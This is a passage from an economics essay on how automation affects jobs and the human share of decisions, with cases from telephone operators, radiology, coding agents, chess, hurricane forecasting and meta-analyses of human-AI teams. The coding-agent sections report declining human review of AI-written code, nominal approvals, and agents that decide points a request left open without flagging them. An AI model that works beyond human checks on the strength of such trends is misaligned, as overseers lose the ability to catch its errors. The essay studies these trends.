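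The payment rule would probably last longest, since the government would have to change it and radiologists would have good reason to object, just as pilots' unions object to smaller crews. But public insurers would be paying for readings that no longer improved the diagnosis, which would give them a reason to drop the rule. The safety case for a second pilot is also stronger than the case for a radiologist on every scan, because an aircraft in flight can't wait if a machine breaks down, whereas most scans can be read later.

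Even if the payment rule survived, it might keep radiologists employed without preserving their influence. Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators also applies to radiologists, since a doctor who is worse than the machine has no good basis for deciding when to overrule it. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Radiologists gain much of that understanding by reading many routine scans as trainees, and autonomous software takes over normal scans first.

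## Programmers, compilers and AI coding agents

AI agents now write most of the code for many programmers, whereas American radiologists still read nearly every scan. By April 2026, about a third of the code changes at one software company were not reviewed by a second person. Compilers had already automated much of the writing of code in the 1950s, and the number of programmers then grew for decades.

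### Three days' work in four hours

The first programmers wrote instructions the computer could execute directly. To add two numbers, they had to tell it to load the first from a specific memory cell, add the contents of another cell and store the result in a third that nothing else was using. A compiler is a program that produces such instructions from notation closer to ordinary mathematics, such as "A = B + C". IBM released one of the first successful compilers, FORTRAN, in 1957, after John Backus and a small team had worked on it for about three years.

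In 1954, the FORTRAN team predicted that its system would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The team's 1957 paper, *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, describes one job in which a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote the program in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. The team acknowledged that a single example it had picked itself was weak evidence.

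Cutting a programming job from three eight-hour days to four hours saves five-sixths of the labour, so the number of programs would have to grow sixfold to keep the same programmers busy. Backus later recalled that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its machine. If labour was half the cost of a program, the formula for employment implies that demand needed a price elasticity of about 3.3 to keep employment from falling. Both thresholds were lower in practice because FORTRAN sped up only the coding, and people still had to work out how to solve the problem.

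Demand for programs grew more than enough to offset the labor that compilers saved. The 1970 census counted about 160,000 programmers in the United States, and the Census Bureau's abstract lists 443,000 in 1983 and 613,000 in 1998. Compilers don't account for all of the growth, because computers also became far cheaper over the same period and every new computer needed programs.

A programmer who wrote 47 FORTRAN statements instead of 1,000 instructions made roughly a twentieth as many small decisions. Hardly any of the decisions left to the compiler mattered to the people who used the program. Each statement had a fixed meaning, so the programmer could predict what the program would calculate. Programmers seldom needed to read the compiler's output.

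An AI agent starts from a request in English, such as "let customers change the delivery address after they pay". Many programs would satisfy that request, and they could differ in what happens if the parcel has already left or whether the delivery charge changes. If the request doesn't cover these points, the agent decides them, and its user may find out only by reading the code or trying the program. Programmers who hand work to an agent therefore give up decisions they kept when they handed work to a compiler.

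### Who decides at each step

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe how teams usually change a program. Someone describes the task in a shared list. A developer works on a separate copy of the code and then submits a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes before they merge them into the main version. Agents can now do much of this, so the change to the delivery address might go as follows in 2026:

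| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Someone describes what customers should be able to do | A person |
| Plan | The agent reads the existing code and works out an approach | The agent, or a person choosing between its proposals |
| Edit | The agent writes the code on a separate copy | The agent, though its user may have to approve each action |
| Test | The agent writes and runs tests | The agent, within any tests the team requires |
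| Review | An AI reviewer comments, and a colleague may read the change | The AI, a person or both |
| Merge | The change joins the main version | A person, or a rule that approves some changes automatically |
| Release | The team publishes a new version | Usually a person |

At the planning step, the agent itself influences how much a person decides. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops working and turns to its user. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent in effect refers some decisions to its user, as Loan Prospector referred doubtful applications to underwriters. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments,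 and it doesn't tell the user about choices it fails to recognise.

AI has also become common in code review. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments while staying involved, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own.

### Much more code, a few more releases

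Demirer and colleagues measured how AI tools affected each stage of this process. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to agents that work alone until they finish a task.

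| Output per developer | After adopting AI tools (without them = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (bundles of related edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The commonly cited 180% rise in coding activity includes fully autonomous agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, because they can't release software directly. Excluding these agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

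Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean that it can't replace it at all. For a single stage in which both inputs count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

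output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1 while the amount of code rises from 1 to 2.8, output grows by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26% in total. Review is then a bottleneck, so writing code faster adds little output until review speeds up too.

The extra releases may not have reached many people. The researchers also tracked four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more numerous since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch has not increased, and a growing share of them do not reach even a modest audience. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. Demand for consumer apps has so far responded much less to cheaper code than demand for cloth once did to cheaper weaving. The marketplace data exclude software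 that companies write for their own use, for which demand may be stronger.

### A company that doubled its output

A company can remove the review bottleneck by asking less of its reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. The size of a typical change also rose from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

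AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they began using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found that output was about 1.5 times as high afterwards. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, so it could have come from better models and review tools or from something unrelated. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, because it paid for the tools without limits and much of its code was new. In code from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by a statistically insignificant 12%, compared with 44% in newer code.

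The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes they had to review:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the volume shows that people reviewed more changes than before. The number of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer rose by roughly two-thirds (0.21 × 3.1 is about 0.65, up from 0.39). But the number that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 0.11 to 0.99 on the same scale. A manager who measured reviewers' workload would have seen human involvement grow while the human share of decisions fell.

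Some of the remaining review was probably in name only. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. With twice the load, reviewers are unlikely to have read every change as closely as they used to, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading of good code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and the share of proposed changes that the company merged stayed almost flat. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and code can work while becoming harder to maintain or easier to attack.

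AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developers. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait by removing the human reviewer. Interviews for *Level Up!* suggest that other teams are also adopting AI review because they have more changes than they can handle.

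### Code that no second person reads

Human review has also declined at organisations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of code changes without visible AI use, a share that has stayed nearly constant since early 2024. The rate for changes with visible AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. It was below 30% for a group the paper calls fleet operators, although colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's changes even before AI agents were in use.

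Review comments fell much further than the review rate. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Comments may have fallen similarly in both groups because reviewers had less time for every change, or because many changes classed as human-written contained undetected AI-written code.

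These figures don't show how much code nobody reads, because a developer may read every line of an agent's change before submitting it, and that wouldn't count as a review. None of these studies measured how often developers do this, which is the largest gap in the evidence on whether people still decide what goes into a program.

### Approving and interrupting an agent

There is better evidence on how people supervise an agent while it works. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user.)

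Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check every step, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In the terms of the decision loop, they move from deciding each case to monitoring. Many of them do seem to pay attention, since they most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. But they can't monitor a long run as closely as a short one, and the longest runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

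People were also less involved in harder work outside Claude Code. Among agents' actions through Anthropic's general service for software developers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used its own model to classify this activity, and the data predate the much stronger models of late 2026.

Approving an AI agent's every action doesn't necessarily mean supervising it more closely. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. A careful user would also approve most requests from an agent that mostly behaves well, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users aren't checking. But a person who clicks "yes" dozens of times an hour soon stops reading the requests. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools,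 considers this fatigue real and prefers a mode in which software screens the agent's actions. If he is right, removing people from thousands of trivial approvals reduces safety only slightly and leaves them more attention for the few that matter.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Skipping human review would matter less if agents' code were nearly always acceptable. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether it is, using open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of such projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are deliberately incomplete, as real ones are. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a good solution fixes both.

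The best model at the launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to its launch announcement. A change that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others earn partial or full marks for quality, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. Since no change can earn more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus's changes must have met every essential requirement, and the true share is probably higher.

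Cognition sells its own coding agent. It also chose large, difficult tasks, so everyday changes should fare better. But many of the failures were the kind that automatic tests can miss. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes for an older benchmark, which grades code by running tests. They would have rejected many changes that passed, some because the code was poorly written and others because it didn't work properly or broke something else. The models in that study are now old, but a company that replaces reviewers with tests can still miss these problems.

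Human judgement therefore still improves a good deal of AI-written code, yet people apply it to a shrinking share of changes. Increasingly, they make the request, choose the plan and occasionally interrupt the agent. They spend more hours on review in total, but in places that review has become nominal. This is happening because agents can write a change quickly, while a person needs almost as long as ever to understand it. Some economists expect the cost of verification to limit automation across the whole economy. As agents improve, a reviewer will have to read more good changes to find each bad one, so companies will have less reason to pay for review. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to skip review with models that were already out of date by the end of 2026.

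### Fewer programmers, more developers, fewer beginners

Official statistics separate programmers, who mainly write and test code, from software developers, who also design the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 121,000 programmers in 2024, a fifth of the household survey's figure for 1998, and about 1.7 million software developers. The decline in programmers doesn't measure automation, because employers have renamed many of the jobs and some of the work moved abroad. Nearly all of the decline also came before AI agents. Still, programming has shrunk as an occupation, while software development, which includes deciding what to build, has become one of the largest professional occupations.

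ADP Research, part of a company that runs payrolls for other firms, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. But the bureau's counts rose over roughly the same period, from about 1.3 million in 2018 to nearly 1.7 million in 2023. The official figures are more reliable for the total because ADP sees only its clients' payrolls.

ADP's records are more useful for comparing age groups because they cover millions of workers every month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations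 was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work.

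Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. Iscenko and Curto Millet, among others, found that exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs also employ more graduates, who may have struggled for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment had fallen 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for education halved the difference to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work left 8 points, which is small enough to be chance. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

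Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be the route by which AI affects jobs, since AI is good at the written knowledge that universities teach. They also note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. That last result makes AI a more plausible cause in general, but it means the 19% figure is not specifically about programmers.

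The October 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows large declines in employment since ChatGPT's release among software developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest group and growth among older developers. This pattern is what we would expect if agents do the simpler coding that beginners used to do while experienced developers direct and review the agents, but the dashboard can't show that this is the cause.

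Developers have so far learned to review code largely by writing it. A firm that hires few beginners today may have few people able to judge its agents' work in ten years, the same problem that Bainbridge foresaw for automated plants. Compilers never created this problem, because programmers could do their jobs well without knowing how to write the instructions that the compiler produced.

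## What decided the outcome in each case

The number of software developers has grown, but their colleagues read a smaller share of the code they write. The number of accounting clerks fell, while people kept making nearly all the decisions that accounts inform. Cockpit jobs grew and pilots kept the important decisions, whereas people in share trading lost both jobs and decisions. Employment and the human share of decisions can therefore move in any combination, and what explains one may not explain the other.

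| Case | Number of people | People per decision | Human share of decisions | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local telephone calls | Rose until the 1940s, then collapsed | No operator on a dialled call | From all to none | The machine did the whole task |
| Bank counters | Steady from 1980 to 2010; down 44% from 2007 to 2025 | Tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13 | Falling, though tellers never decided much | New branches, then mobile banking |
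| Accounts and spreadsheets | Clerks −36%, accountants +60% since 1983 | Minutes per recalculation instead of a day | Nearly all | Software calculated but didn't choose |
| Mortgage approval | Loan clerks rose and fell with lending | Less underwriting; most other work remained | Referral rate fell from 55% to under 13% in one test | The model predicted default better |
| Share trading | 600 market makers to 2 at one bank, plus 200 engineers | Almost nobody per trade | Close to none of the trades | Speed |
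| Airline cockpits | Places to fill up 36% from 1980 to 2019 | Crew per flight fell from 2.58 to 2 | High for routes and emergencies | Safety rules and more flights |
| American medical scans | Radiologists up about 10% in ten years | One doctor for nearly every scan | Nearly all | Payment rules and rising demand |
| Software changes | Developers up, beginners probably down | Twice as many changes per developer at one company | Colleagues' review fell from 89% to 68% there | Checking takes longer than writing |

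Each row uses its own unit for people per decision, so the column shows how a case changed but can't rank the cases.

### More customers, more jobs

Growing demand mainly affects the number of jobs, and it protects them only while a person still has to work on each additional case. It more than made up for smaller cockpit crews and almost made up for urban bank branches needing fewer tellers.

Automation caused little of this growth. Telephone calls, flights and medical scans increased mainly for other reasons, such as rising incomes and an ageing population. The closest parallels to Bessen's cotton mills are the spreadsheet and the compiler, which made calculations and programs so much cheaper that people found many new uses for them.

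More demand did not raise the human share of decisions in any of the eight cases. It helped lower that share in two, by giving AT&T a reason to automate its exchanges in large cities and by giving code reviewers more changes than they could handle.

### The last two per cent of a task

Bessen's example of weaving shows that jobs can survive even when people keep only a small share of the work. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Because each yard needed only 2% as much labour as before, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. If machines had taken over the last 2% as well, no growth in output could have preserved the weaving jobs.

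The human share of the work depends on whether the machine can finish a case without a person. Dial exchanges and cash machines could, as could Loan Prospector when it accepted an application. Spreadsheets always left someone to choose what to do with the result. After software took over the main decision on loans, clerks kept their jobs because someone still had to collect and check applicants' payslips.

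Speed decided the outcome only in share trading, where slow traders lose money to faster ones. Coding agents are also much faster than people, but a company that waits a day for a colleague's review loses only that time. Mortgage lenders could also have kept waiting for underwriters, but they stopped because the software was cheaper and more accurate.

### Who has to prove that the machine is safe

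The difficulty of checking automated work had opposite effects in different cases. Freddie Mac could easily measure its model's record because borrowers either kept up their payments or fell behind, and it referred fewer loans to underwriters as the model improved. Software flaws are harder to count because they can stay hidden for years. Someone has to read each change to find them, and companies have responded by reading fewer changes. Airline accidents are so rare that nobody can yet show that one pilot is as safe as two during cruise, so regulators still require two.

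An aircraft manufacturer must prove that a smaller crew is safe before an airline can fly with one, whereas a software company can usually stop having people review code changes without proving anything. The effort required for checking therefore keeps people involved only where someone has to justify removing them.

Laws best protect a person's role in a decision when they name both the person and the task, as the two-pilot rule and the American payment rule for scans do. A rejected borrower's right to reasons doesn't protect underwriters, because software can supply the reasons. Regulators can also withdraw specific protections, as they did for flight engineers in 1965 and for the New York Stock Exchange's floor in 2005. The evidence on liability is weaker, since nobody has measured how many radiologists liability keeps in work.

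A new way of delivering a service can eliminate the work, as mobile banking did by replacing many branch visits. Bessen treats self-service as separate from automation because it moves work to customers, and sees no particular reason to expect it to cause large overall job losses. This may be right for the whole economy, where people who lose one job can find another, but that did little to help tellers.

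### When the causes conflicted

In some of the most informative cases, two causes pushed in opposite directions. Rapid growth in calls increased the need for telephone operators, while a machine that could complete a local call alone reduced it. For radiologists, the opposing causes were the machine's accuracy and the payment rule.

Floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange lost most of their work even though they made prices more accurate. The benefit was spread over so many investors that few had a reason to trade elsewhere when the floor closed in 2020.

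In the first two conflicts, a fixed condition outweighed a gradual cause. Growing demand can't bring the operator back if the machine needs nobody, and better software can't remove a doctor if a rule requires one. After 2005, neither the technology nor a rule required floor traders, so they had to rely on doing better than machines working alone and on somebody being willing to pay for the difference.

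### Chess teams and the end of their advantage

Chess has the longest record of whether people can improve a machine's decisions. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two measures that are easy to confuse. If P is performance, then

augmentation = P(person with machine) − P(person alone)

synergy = P(person with machine) − the better of P(person alone) and P(machine alone)

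A weak chess player plays much better with a strong program than alone, because the program prevents most of the player's mistakes. This is augmentation. The pair shows synergy only if it also plays better than the program does alone. An employer who cares only about results has no reason to keep a person who doesn't improve on the machine's results, however much the machine helps that person.

World chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and teams combining the two, which players called centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently finished first, although programs were already stronger than any human player.

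Their advantage was narrow even then. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later, stronger program to evaluate 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred moves. They did slightly worse than the computers when Regan ranked performances by average error size, which may be partly because some of the computers had more time to calculate.

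Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such teams to find out where their advantage came from. One member, Maia, is a program trained to imitate human play. The other, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. A win against the opposing program scored 1 point and a draw ½.

| Evenly matched team | Average score per game |
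|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong chess program as manager | up to 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained to learn which member to trust | 0.54 |
| Team with a manager that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The team gained because its members made different mistakes. The gain was smaller with a somewhat stronger Leela, and with a much stronger one, neither of the realistic managers achieved any gain. The manager that could simulate the rest of the game still did, so Maia, the weaker player, still found a few valuable moves that Leela missed. But nobody could use that manager in a real game, because it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will reply. Maia only imitates a human player and doesn't look ahead as a person would. Still, the results suggest that people may lose their role in decisions while they still have good ideas,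 because nobody can tell which of their ideas are good.

### How a helpful person becomes a harmful one

Simple arithmetic shows how the same skill can stop being useful. Suppose a machine gets a fraction e of its decisions wrong, and a person reviews them all. The person corrects a fraction c of the wrong decisions and mistakenly changes a fraction f of the right ones. Then

net gain from review = e × c − (1 − e) × f

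Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a machine's errors (c = 0.5) and spoils 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05). If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, review reduces errors, because out of 100 decisions the reviewer fixes 10 and spoils 4. If the machine's error rate falls to 2%, the same reviewer fixes 1 and spoils about 5. The break-even point is an error rate of f ÷ (c + f), or about 9%. A sensible reviewer would overrule a better machine less often, which would limit the damage but also bring the review closer to nominal oversight.

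Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program, seems to have passed this point. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, used to beat opponents by finding strong moves whose value lay further ahead than programs could search. In 1996 Edwards won a North American tournament with nine more wins than losses. The world title took only two wins, one of them through an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) attributes the title partly to luck. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws, and one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games.

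The draws show that one player's judgement rarely gives an advantage over another's. They don't prove that people now add nothing, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw anyway. In faster chess, a program playing alone won a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best human-computer team came third.

People still have a role in computer chess. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, in centaur tournaments, where people play with the help of programs, and in tournaments where programs play by themselves but people select and tune them. Chess skill predicted results only in the ordinary tournaments. In the others, results depended on how well people handled the programs, an ability that was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. Someone who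 tunes a program may decide who wins the tournament without choosing any of the moves. Share traders similarly went from making individual trades to adjusting settings.

### Hurricane forecasts and hurricane warnings

Unlike chess players, who have all the relevant information on the board, weather forecasters may know things that a model doesn't, and they also have to help the public decide what to do. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center compare many computer models and then publish an official forecast of each storm's track and strength. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the specialists began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 the center added one from Google DeepMind to some of the blended forecasts they consult.

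Through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model beat the specialists' official forecasts of hurricane tracks by as much as 30% at five days, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). On storm strength, it was about as accurate as the official forecasts. The specialists could see the model's forecasts before issuing their own, so on tracks, people and machines together did worse than one machine alone.

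The 2026 comparison covers only part of a season, and mostly Pacific storms, because the first Atlantic hurricane formed in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the Florida Panhandle from the start for that hurricane, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The results for 2025 were similar but closer. The center's review of that season found that official forecasts beat most models, but DeepMind's was slightly better at short range, according to the Miami Herald (2026). In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model also beat the official forecast from two to five days ahead, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes*.

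Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is better than any individual model. That is hard to reconcile with the center's own review. Hogsett also gives a "resounding" no when asked whether AI will replace forecasters, arguing that somebody has to understand the tools and communicate the risk.

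Lowry gives a better reason to keep the specialists. Models can swing back and forth every few hours, while specialists adjust their forecasts gradually, knowingly giving up some accuracy so that officials can plan evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts kept shifting. The official forecast moved steadily east, and a former branch chief at the center thought it settled on the right track sooner. Average track error doesn't measure this steadiness. However, averaging a model's successive forecasts might make them steadier without a specialist.

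Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, told AFP that specialists also examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm that gives track probabilities does not do. Their work resembles that of the credit analyst who phones a car dealer about a suspicious address. This extra analysis may explain why specialists keep up better when forecasting a storm's strength than its track, though a future model could use the same data.

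People still issue the official forecasts and warnings, even though their track forecasts are no more accurate than the best machine's. A public agency is responsible for the warnings, and it wants more from them than accuracy. Issuing a warning also requires judging how many needless evacuations to accept in order to avoid one that comes too late.

### More than a hundred experiments on human-AI teams

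Chess and hurricanes might be unusual, but there is broader evidence. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. From 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that reported how well people, AI and the two together had each performed the same task, which gave them 370 comparisons.

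Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one group's average is half a standard deviation higher than the other's. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) describe a later study of experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

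| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 study** | | |
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
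| The better of the two, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| **2026 study** | | |
| People alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly in 81% of cases and the AI in 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

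The comparison is slightly unfair to the teams. When people and AI have similar ability, chance helps determine which scores higher in an experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate real ability. That bias is probably too small to explain a loss of half a standard deviation. A more serious limitation is that the experiments may not resemble real workplaces. They also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where teams might be most useful.

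In over 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Swedish breast screening divided the work in a related way, with software deciding how many radiologists should read each mammogram. This worked better than the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists were only shown the AI's opinion.

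In the 2026 study, AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports dividing the work, although these experiments may also have differed in other ways. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. That gap looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

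If these averages hold outside the laboratory, people will improve fewer of a machine's decisions as AI overtakes them at more tasks. But they may not leave those decisions at once. Hurricane specialists have stayed even though their track forecasts are less accurate than the machine's, while floor traders lost most of their work even though they improved prices. Doing better than the machine is a reason to keep a person, but it matters only if someone with the power to keep them cares about it.

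### Famous cases and moving end dates

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of seven causes. Each cause can be present or absent, which gives 128 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Someone who knows how a case turned out can nearly always find a cause that fits it.

These cases are also famous partly because they surprised people. Economists discuss bank tellers because cash machines seemed certain to replace them, and commentators discuss radiologists because Hinton's forecast failed. A machine that replaced a few hundred clerks as expected would attract little attention. The well-known cases therefore probably understate how often automation eliminates jobs, though telephone operators are famous because so many of them lost theirs.

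The lesson drawn from a case can depend on when it is assessed. In 2016, Bessen used bank tellers as an example of automation increasing employment, but banks had already been cutting teller jobs for years. Telephone operators' jobs would also have looked fairly safe in 1940. Radiology and programming are still changing, so their rows in the table describe the situation so far, not the final outcome.

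Changes in job titles make the counts less certain. Many programmers became software developers without changing employers. Bessen notes that the United States has fewer telephone operators but more receptionists, and fewer typesetters but more graphic designers. Some of these changes moved work from one group to another, while others mostly renamed the same job.

Deregulation also helped banks and airlines expand, so technology wasn't the only cause of the job growth that followed. The telephone study is the strongest evidence on jobs because it compares cities that changed at different times. For tellers, pilots and accountants, there is no comparable group that the technology didn't affect. The car-loan experiment assigned applications at random, but it shows whose decisions were better, not what happened to underwriters' jobs.

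### One occupation out of 270

Bessen's study avoided the bias towards famous occupations by covering all of the roughly 270 in the 1950 US census, and found that only elevator operators had disappeared mainly through automation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because their technology became obsolete. By these figures, about one occupation in seven disappeared, nearly always for reasons other than automation.

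Classifying some lost occupations as obsolete makes automation look rarer than it was. Telegraph operators are classified this way, though they too lost their jobs to new technology. Even elevator operators kept their jobs for decades after the automatic elevator was invented in 1900. Passengers took about 50 years to feel comfortable in one.

The finding is even weaker evidence about who makes decisions, because an occupation stays on the list no matter what share of its decisions people no longer make. Telephone operators stayed on it, although machines had connected every local call since 1978. Bank tellers did too, although most customers now do their banking elsewhere. The elevator operator's main decision, where to stop the car, was never very important, and passengers usually made it.

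Bessen's broader statistical work has the same gap. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) studied detailed occupations since 1980 and found that those using computers grew faster, even when their work was highly routine. At the average level of computer use, they grew about 1.7% a year faster. Most of this gain came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, leaving a net gain of only 0.45% a year. Accountants and accounting clerks fit this pattern well. But computer use may have spread fastest in occupations that were growing anyway, and the measure doesn't distinguish a clerk who uses a computer to reach a decision from one who types in what the computer has decided.

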